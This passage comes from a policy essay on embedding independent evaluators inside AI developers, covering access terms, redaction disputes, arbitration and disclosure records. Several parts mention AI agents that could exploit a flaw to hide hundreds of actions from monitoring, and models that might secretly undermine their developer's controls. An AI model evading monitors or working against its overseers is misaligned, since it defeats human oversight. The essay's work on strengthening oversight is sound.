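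Evaluators can learn from systems, people and documents, and Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three. A document may reveal that a safety test used only weak attacks. An engineer may describe a workaround that nobody wrote down, which evaluators can then test on the live system. The paper recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk work. The developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. However, employees who know that evaluators are reading their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, so evaluators shouldn't treat a lack of concerns in those messages as evidence that nobody is worried.

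**Duration.** An assessment of fixed length is easy to plan, but it can end before the evaluators have answered important questions. Continuing until they have answered an agreed list of questions avoids this, but the cost is unpredictable, and the evaluators and the developer may disagree about when an answer is good enough. Charnock and colleagues prefer to keep evaluators inside the developer continuously, because developers change their models and safeguards so often that a finding can be out of date within weeks.

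When evaluators can't be at a developer continuously, someone has to decide when they visit. A developer that decides case by case may invite them when it expects good results, and a fixed schedule gives it time to clean up before each visit. Reviews after a serious incident or a big increase in a model's abilities are well timed, but evaluators depend on the developer to tell them about the event. Surprise inspections are normal in drug factories and British restaurants, but they are harder to arrange at an AI company, which has to vet evaluators and issue them with laptops. A developer could make surprise visits practical by doing both in advance. As a stopgap, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular reviews with extra ones after major events.

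The access agreement should protect evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith testing within the scope, preserve their whistleblowing rights, and leave them in control of their report. Evaluators should send findings to a named senior employee and, if that person doesn't resolve them, to the board or a similar body.

These recommendations rest mainly on reasoning and on practice in other industries, because there have been few embedded assessments. In March 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices never left the building. Both pilots found previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI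 says it has fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Nobody has tested whether the same people would have found less in the same number of days with good remote access.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews, and those in the middle tier get more information. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, for which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish.

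OpenAI has no tiers and negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors. The table draws on Anthropic's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), press reports of the Anthropic deal, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted by ITPro and by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's entry in the last column comes from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

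| Arrangement | People | Length | Scope | Staff they may speak to | Internal messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with listed exceptions | Internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six | Four months | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developer | Employees OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can suggest names | No Slack |
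| OpenAI and METR | — | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A monitoring assessment is still under negotiation | — | No Slack |
| OpenAI and Transluce | — | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No Slack |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | The inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | — | No Slack |

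Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Anthropic's exceptions to the evaluators' access are customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. According to the article, Anthropic will still generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when a question really depends on them.

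A narrow scope isn't necessarily a weakness. A single bad example could refute one of the claims Apollo is checking, that training did not reward models for undermining their developer's controls. Six people told to look at "risks, incidents and safety practices" could spend months reading without refuting anything. But Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed for embedded evaluators when he called on all the leading companies to host them.

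### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access too. The terms OpenAI announced on 16 November are more restrictive. Von Arx criticised their narrow scope and said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from, such as an engineer whose manager has ignored a warning.

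OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards, that assessors have the right to ask for other interviewees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

In early December Apollo itself complained. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had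 tried to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

The critics are right that the November terms are not what Altman promised, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without approval. Whether the terms are too narrow for the job Apollo took on is a separate question. Another of the four claims is that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not check this, because records of one training run don't show what other models did while staff were using them. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

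An oversight body can check for this problem before an assessment starts. For each claim, it should ask the evaluator what evidence would prove the claim false, then check whether the agreed access covers that evidence. If it doesn't, the developer should either add the access or drop the claim.

### Two days that became six

The Hugging Face investigation shows that access has limited value without enough people to use it. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out how its agents had behaved. OpenAI and the evaluators had planned two days on site. After earlier versions of the report showed gaps, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days.

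The evaluators had roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board. Reading just the message board entries, at one a minute, would take a person about ten years of full-time work. The evaluators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The evaluators also faced limits unrelated to staffing. They couldn't send questions to the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under review.

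The team could have checked the AI agents' reading by having a person reread 300 transcripts, chosen at random from those the agents had called harmless. If the person found no mistakes, the agents had probably misread no more than about 1% of the transcripts they called harmless. But even at an optimistic 20 minutes each, the rereading would take 100 hours, more than two thirds of the 144 hours that three people have for all their work in six eight-hour days.

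An oversight body should ask for a capacity estimate along with the access terms. The estimate should state how much material there is, how much of it people will read, how evaluators will check the rest, and who pays for computing, since a developer that supplies computing credits can also withdraw them. The agreement should also let evaluators extend their stay if they find more than they expected, without having to negotiate for extra days halfway through.

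The main practical objection to Anthropic's arrangement is also limited capacity. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with employee-level access will each receive as many documents as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up with them. He would treat their findings as pilot results unless Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

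### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps staff permanently on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, and the examiners are meant to narrow that gap.

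The biggest difference between bank examiners and METR is authority. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them home after a harsh finding. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A month later, Anthropic published its terms, which give METR the right to publish without approval. That right is useful, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep hosting METR.

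Krell's point about numbers is weaker than it looks. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, but the US nuclear regulator requires only two resident inspectors per plant. However, nuclear plants change slowly, and their inspectors have detailed rules to check them against. Embedded evaluators at an AI company have few such rules, and the systems they examine may change every week.

People who work inside a company for years may also come to see things its way, which researchers call capture. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties this close would have to step aside. Bank regulators try to prevent capture by rotating examiners and making some senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they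 supervised.

The auditors in Gujarat showed that rotation alone doesn't make inspectors honest. Unlike them, METR isn't paid by the company it examines, but Anthropic still chose it.

American banking offers some evidence on what rotation between organisations can achieve. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at intervals set by law. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. The gap had more to do with the weight state examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their resources.

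These examinations were periodic rather than resident, but the design would suit AI. If a second organisation replaced METR for every third review, the oversight body could compare the two on the same company. A consistent gap between their findings would mean that one was too lenient or too harsh, and the oversight body could then look at the evidence to find out which.

Individuals should rotate too. With a team of six, replacing two people a year gives everyone a three-year term and always leaves four who know the company's systems. If there are too few qualified people to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest having evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings. Anthropic's terms may make that difficult. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The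 agreement should therefore authorize at least two METR staff outside the team to read everything it finds.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

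The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Mowshowitz describes all three as closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. After the November announcement, they also criticised the terms for OpenAI's new assessors, saying the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things.

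Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about sensitive information and employees can sincerely believe it allows them to help an evaluator. Whoever is right, an employee who wonders whether to mention a problem to Apollo now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Nobody has measured whether employees have become less willing to talk, and doing so would be hard because people who keep quiet leave no record.

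Developers can reduce the danger by writing a clear rule before the evaluators arrive. Anthropic's rule is a good model. Its staff may tell METR anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for information in the listed categories. An employee can follow that rule without asking a lawyer, whereas under OpenAI's approach she first has to know whether she is on the approved list.

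Evaluators also need to speak to staff without a manager in the room. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to Reuters. Evaluators could choose some interviewees at random from a staff list, so that nobody can tell who volunteered. Anonymous questionnaires would reach people who won't risk an interview, though in a small team a respondent may be easy to identify.

The developer should also have to notify the oversight body before it disciplines anyone over contact with an evaluator. The body would have no say in the decision, but it could ask which rule the employee broke, whether that rule was in writing at the time, and whether the company had punished anyone for the same thing when no evaluator was involved. Illinois protects safety staff who report a danger, but that protection might not cover an employee who answers an evaluator's routine question.

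### An arbiter for disputes over access

Charnock and colleagues want a developer that refuses a request to give the evaluator its reasons. But the developer still decides whether its refusal stands, even if the evaluator finds those reasons weak. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitrator settle such disputes, but the details need working out.

Two people could serve as the arbiter, one with experience of confidential commercial disputes and the other an engineer with no ties to either side. Both parties would approve them before the assessment starts and pay their fees in advance, so that neither can hold up a case by not paying. The developer would vet them early and set up their access. In American patent cases, outsiders already read a rival company's source code on secured computers, where no copies leave the room and every visit is logged.

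A dispute might go like this:

1. The evaluator submits a written request that names the record, system or person, and the claim it would help to check.
2. The developer has two working days to agree, offer a safer alternative or refuse. A refusal must cite one of the exceptions in the agreement, such as customer data.
3. If the evaluator objects, the arbiter looks at the disputed material and hears both sides, in private if necessary.
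4. Within five working days, the arbiter grants the request, grants it in a more limited form or rejects it, with written reasons for both parties and the oversight body.
5. The assessment's end date moves back by the length of the dispute.

Without the last step, a developer could win by being slow. A three-week argument would use up half of Transluce's six weeks.

Developers will object to an outsider ordering them to reveal their most valuable secrets, but the arbiter can usually choose something less drastic. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's view that training data is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk, so evaluators could see a random sample. Evaluators could also give the developer their own tests to run on unfinished versions of a model. Some material, such as privileged legal advice, should be exempt. Evaluators can abuse the process by asking for everything in the hope of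 finding something, so the arbiter should reject requests that aren't tied to a claim.

If a developer defies a ruling, the arbiter has only the remedies in the contract. The contract could require the evaluator to report "insufficient evidence" on the claim and tell the oversight body why. A regulator with legal powers, such as the European Commission, could demand the information.

In the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, an arbiter would have asked Meinke which records he had requested and asked Chen which exception applied. The oversight body would then have known whether OpenAI had refused something Apollo needed or whether Apollo had complained before asking for the records.

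The oversight body should also record how many cases are brought and who wins them. If one side wins nearly all of them, the exceptions are probably too broad or the requests too careless. If nobody brings a case in the first year, the body should ask the evaluators in private whether they got everything they wanted or stopped asking.

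## Publishing the choices and the findings

The hospital might announce that independent experts red-teamed its chatbot and found no serious failures. A patient group can judge that announcement only if it can see the findings, the choices behind the tests, and the reasons for those choices. The oversight body should handle publication of the findings separately from publication of the choices, because findings can show an attacker what works, which choices rarely do.

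### What can safely become public

Publishing most of the choices would give competitors nothing useful. For example, a competitor can't learn how a model works from the fact that a patient group proposed the insulin questions or that a nurse spent 22 hours on them.

Some details should be left out of the published version. If the exact test questions are published, the developer can train the chatbot to answer them. A test plan for an unreleased model can reveal its launch date. A list of rejected targets can show attackers where nobody has looked. A thief who read "records leaked through the pharmacy connection: postponed for lack of time" would know to try the pharmacy connection first. The public version could read "privacy: one target postponed until June", while the oversight body keeps the full entry.

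The developer can commit to its choices before testing without revealing them. The oversight body publishes only the pre-evaluation plan's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the plan. When the plan comes out at launch, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody rewrote the plan after seeing the results.

Findings need more care than choices because, as Lee (2024) points out in *No Safety Without Standards*, describing how a team got past a model's safeguards can itself give attackers a blueprint. The developer can still publish the hazard, the number of attempts and failures, the version tested and whether anyone has confirmed a fix. It may have to keep the wording of a working attack and the harmful reply private.

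How long findings stay private depends on the hazard. The insulin question can be published right away, because the people who type it are patients, and publishing it would warn them. An attack that reveals other patients' records should stay secret until the developer has fixed the flaw. Instructions for making a pathogen should never be published and should go only to the government agency that handles such threats.

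A rule that keeps a flaw secret until it is fixed needs a deadline, or a slow developer can keep it secret for years. Computer security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days before they publish, and the oversight body could start with that figure. Some weaknesses in language models have no complete fix. The hospital should hear about these at once, and the public should learn that they exist after 90 days, but the working attack should stay private. The evaluator should rerun the attack before anyone lists a flaw as fixed.

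### A disclosure record

The body can require one standard record for every evaluation. The entries below are invented for the hospital's chatbot, which has not yet launched.

| Field | Example entry | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Build 14, with its standing instructions, not connected to the pharmacy | With the findings |
| Who proposed each target | Insulin rationing: a patient group. Leaked records: the developer | At launch |
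| Targets rejected, and why | Long conversations in Spanish: the developer said there was no time. The body disagreed | At launch, in general terms if the detail would help attackers |
| Team skills and hours | Diabetes nurse, 22 hours. Two patients, 20 hours each. Security tester, 40 hours | With the findings |
| Conflicts of interest | The security tester worked for the developer until 2024 and judged no replies | With the findings |
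| Success criteria | A reply fails if it suggests less than the prescribed dose without a clinician's agreement. Limit: 1%, set by the hospital's board | Hash before testing, text at launch |
| Changes to the criteria | 12 May: the evaluator added two borderline examples after the pilot round | With the findings |
| Access refused | Complaints from before January. The developer cited customer data, and the arbiter agreed | With the findings |
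| Redactions | Two passages, both about the appointments system. Neither affects the conclusions | With the findings |
| Limits of the result | Covers single questions only. Expires in six months or when the pharmacy connection goes live | With the findings, then updated after every change |

For a chatbot that patients already use, the body can publish the targets and criteria before testing starts, because there is no launch date to protect. The record should describe testers by role, since a patient who helped test for self-harm advice may not want her name online.

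Developers will object that lawyers for an injured patient could use the list of rejected targets to show that the company knew about a danger and chose not to test for it. That risk is real, and a developer could respond by never writing down a target it might reject. The oversight body can limit such omissions by logging proposals itself as they arrive from patients, evaluators and staff. A developer that recorded a good reason for each rejection would also have a better defence in court than one with no record.

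Existing standards cover parts of this record. STREAM, a 2025 proposal for reporting test results in the documents developers publish with a model, started with chemical and biological risks. It concentrates on what a test measured, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions, so a developer could follow it closely and still leave out a hazard it never tested. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is mainly about the conditions they need to work independently. California's rules for registered auditors, which start in 2029, do cover untested areas and gaps in access.

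Kalkar and colleagues want a final report to connect each conclusion to its evidence, explain conflicting results and name the conditions nobody tested. Their pre-evaluation plan records the question the evaluator chose, but not the ones it rejected. The most useful additions are the fields for who proposed each target and what the evaluator rejected, because they let a patient group check whether anyone took its proposal seriously.

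### Who receives which report

Publishing everything and publishing nothing aren't the only options. Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of reporting.

- The company and the oversight body get the full report and the evidence, including confidential material. A regulator or court gets them too if the company has to correct something.
- Arbitrators, and panels that review a disputed finding, get the parts that bear on their case.
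- The developer and the organisation that uses the product each get the findings about their own system. The hospital would learn how the chatbot handles its patients' questions, but not how the larger company trained the underlying model.
- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations, such as which failures keep recurring.
- The public gets a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limits.

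Once the report is final, the company would have a set period to fix faults, dispute findings with reasons, or do both. The evaluator would then retest the fixes, and unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record.

The anonymous pool is the scheme's weakest part, because there are so few leading developers that readers could easily trace a pooled finding about "one developer's voice assistant". Pooling works better for hospital chatbots, if there are dozens of them.

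The public statement should also give a result for each serious hazard, including "insufficient evidence" where that applies, and include the disclosure record. A single overall result for the hospital's chatbot would average a good record on wound care with a bad one on insulin. The people most exposed to the chatbot's mistakes would then get the least detailed report.

### Who controls the text

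A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove certain information from an evaluator's report. Contracts differ in how much the developer may remove and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. The table compares five recent arrangements. Its sources for four of them are METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol, CNA's report on the monitoring review, Reuters on Anthropic's terms for its embedded evaluators, and Apollo's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz. For the report on Anthropic's research, the source is uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German.

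| Case | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve the text | METR described the approval rule and its effects |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI received 61 pages and could redact. Both sides agreed to publish only a broad summary | The evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own |
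| METR on the speed of Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could publish its overall conclusions, and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings | METR can challenge a redaction in public without revealing what it hides |
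| OpenAI's terms for Apollo, November 2026 | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

OpenAI had an informal understanding with METR that it would check METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

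OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts on confidentiality. One treats the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator bound by it couldn't tell readers what it had agreed to. Another lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results from models that are already public. If the leading labs keep releasing a model about every two months, a finding about an unreleased version could come out a dozen models later.

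OpenAI also reviews publications for factual accuracy. Developers do catch real mistakes, but a right to approve facts lets a company dispute any sentence it dislikes. It would be better if the developer sent corrections and the evaluator decided which to accept. If they still disagree, the report can print both views.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring had a better reason for secrecy. According to CNA, the evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. A full account would help attackers, and perhaps also the monitored AI agents if they can search the web. But forbidding evaluators to say that OpenAI removed something doesn't protect the system. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

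### The report on Anthropic's research

METR's November report is the hardest case because Anthropic gave METR deep access and then removed much of what METR had learned from it. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

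METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, according to a METR post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in the same article. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

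His argument is strong for descriptions of the techniques that speed up research, but weaker for figures on the size of the speed-up. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because commercial interest and safety are both reasons to make the same redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

According to the summary on uncutnews.ch, much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts' readings would be most valuable for evidence like this, but they can't offer any because they can't see it. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's redactions included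 the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to accept one of METR's least certain conclusions without being able to check it.

METR published unwelcome findings despite the redactions. It compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports. METR also included a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss. An oversight body should ask every evaluator for such a table.

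An evaluator's right to say that a redaction matters is therefore useful, but it doesn't show readers the evidence that was removed. METR also found that it couldn't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid. Someone other than the developer and the evaluator has to read the redacted passages.

### What the later terms leave open

The companies' positions changed substantially within a few weeks. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. Ten days later, it announced terms that let METR publish without approval.

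Those terms don't extend to evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which still need its approval to publish, according to Reuters. The company told reporters it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. But newcomers are the most likely to see risks that established evaluators miss, and they would have the least freedom to publish them. A fairer rule would give newcomers narrower access at first but the same right to publish.

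Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Checking makes sense because an engineer can be wrong about something outside her own work, but the company being assessed shouldn't be the one to decide whether her account is usable. Apollo may at least tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and how that limits its conclusions.

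For the hospital, the oversight body could ask for a contract with four terms. The evaluator may publish its conclusions without approval. The developer may redact only on listed grounds, such as patients' data or a working attack. The developer has ten working days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. The evaluator marks each redaction where it occurs in the report, gives the ground for it, and states whether it affects a conclusion.

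That last statement can be very short. METR stated at the top of its report on four companies in early 2026 that, except where noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A list of what was removed also helps. In a comment on an internet forum, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed from the report on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions. The list revealed no secrets and should have been in the report.

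### Judging redactions in confidence

METR has a method for judging redactions, which it developed for risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff compared the full text with the redacted one and assessed four things:

- **Scope.** What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
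- **Justification.** Are the reasons it gave in public the right ones?
- **Balance.** Do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality.** Do any of them bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

METR judged the small redactions in that report reasonable, but still recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information on how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. The final version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. It left out the figure, but readers could at least learn that an independent reviewer had seen it.

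METR applied the criteria again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, this time to five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought the fifth, labelled "public safety", also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR accepted all five but said that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

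METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included information that it had shared privately but left out of the report. A developer can avoid redactions by leaving awkward evidence out of the first draft. An oversight body should therefore compare the public report with both the unredacted text and the evaluator's list of evidence.

Two members of the oversight body could check the redactions against the four criteria on a secured computer at the developer's premises, without taking copies away. They would publish the number of redactions, the ground for each, and their verdict. Where a redaction went too far, they could ask for something less drastic, such as a range instead of an exact figure, a one-sentence summary, or a date when the passage will be published. If the developer refused, the case would go to the arbiter who settles disputes over access.

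Materiality is the hardest of the four to judge, because people who have read the full text can't easily imagine not knowing it. The body could test it by comparing the estimates of members who read only the redacted report with those of members who read the full version. Suppose three members read the redacted report on the hospital's chatbot and put the chance that the chatbot exceeds the agreed failure limit at about 5%, while three others read the full version and say about 40%. The redactions then hide something that matters, even if each one looks harmless by itself. With so few readers in each group, the body should treat only large gaps as meaningful.

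Members who hold secrets can also leak them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, and they use codenames. The oversight body could do the same, but its own security also needs checking. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

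### Signs that publication is failing

A run of favourable reports may mean that the chatbot is good, or that the unfavourable reports were never published. The oversight body can check by comparing the number of evaluations started with the number that led to a public statement. If nine evaluations started and six led to statements, it should ask what happened to the other three.

METR (2026) is an example of an unfavourable report that a developer allowed to be published. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence Anthropic had presented, and it accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. If an evaluator publishes nothing this critical of any client in several years, the oversight body should look at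 its unpublished drafts.

A review can change a lot between draft and publication without outsiders noticing. METR disclosed that an earlier version of its 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, which is what a review should achieve. But a developer could get the same drop by pressing the evaluator until it removed issues. Reporting both counts, with a reason for each issue removed, would let readers see which had happened.

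Unmentioned access limits are harder to spot. A report may describe the chatbot's complaints procedure in detail but omit that the evaluator never saw a complaint. The "access refused" field makes this omission harder, because the evaluator would have to write a false "none". The oversight body can check the field against the arbiter's cases and the evaluator's written requests.

People may also keep relying on a report after the version it describes has changed. A brochure can still include a good result after the hospital has connected the chatbot to its pharmacy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding shouldn't automatically carry over to another setting or group of users either. A clinic in another country might buy the chatbot because of that brochure, even if nobody tested it on the clinic's patients. The oversight body should keep the public statements on its own website, mark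 each one as expired when the version changes, and search the developer's advertising twice a year for results that no longer apply.

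## Choosing which safety trade-offs go to the public and how to ask

The disclosure record for the hospital's chatbot shows that the board set a limit of 1% on dangerous replies about rationing insulin. Anyone can see who chose the figure, but the patients who would get those replies had no say in it. Fazelpour and colleagues want democratic input into trade-offs like this in at least some cases. The oversight body has to work out which cases need it and how to ask the public.

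### Separating facts from values

Most decisions in an evaluation involve both questions of fact, which evidence can settle even if nobody has collected it yet, and questions of value, which remain open after everyone agrees on the facts. The oversight body has to separate the two before it consults anyone.

| Decision | What experts can establish | What the public can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to test first | How likely and how severe each harm is | Whether many treatable injuries matter more than one death, and whether children come first |
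| How many legitimate questions the chatbot may refuse | How many dangerous replies each filter setting prevents, and where refused patients turn instead | How many refusals one prevented reply is worth |
| How much privacy to give up for monitoring | What each kind of monitoring would catch, and who could read the messages | Whether the extra safety justifies letting strangers read them |
| How long to delay the launch for another test | What the test could find, and how patients manage in the meantime | Whether the possible finding is worth the wait |
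| What failure rate to accept | The measured rate and how uncertain it is | How much harm is tolerable, given who benefits and who gets hurt |

The second row illustrates the split with numbers. Suppose patients ask 10,000 questions a year about making insulin last, and the chatbot gives 100 dangerous replies without a filter. A light filter refuses 300 questions and leaves 60 dangerous replies. A stricter filter refuses 1,500 and leaves 20. Moving from the light filter to the stricter one adds 1,200 refusals and prevents 40 dangerous replies, or 30 extra refusals per reply prevented. Refusing all 10,000 questions would prevent the last 20 dangerous replies, at 425 extra refusals per reply prevented. The evaluator can supply these figures, but expertise can't settle whether 425 is too many. Patients might think so, particularly if a nurse reports that people whom the chatbot refuses tend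 to guess.

Experts can present a value judgment as a fact without noticing, usually with words like "safe" or "negligible". The oversight body can ask what evidence would change the expert's mind. If nothing would, the expert is probably expressing a value. Even the amount of testing depends partly on values, because Kaur's calculation requires a figure for how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. The public could help choose that figure.

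Asking the public for facts is also a mistake. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) quizzed 319 Americans before and after an online forum on AI glasses. The share who could identify what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. The public can still judge whether strangers should read their messages, but they shouldn't choose the attack methods or the AI judge.

### Which questions are worth sending

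Consulting the public properly takes weeks or months, so it won't happen for most value questions. Meta, which has held public forums on its technology since 2022, picks topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. These criteria are sensible, but Meta applies them itself and can leave out any question whose answer might be inconvenient.

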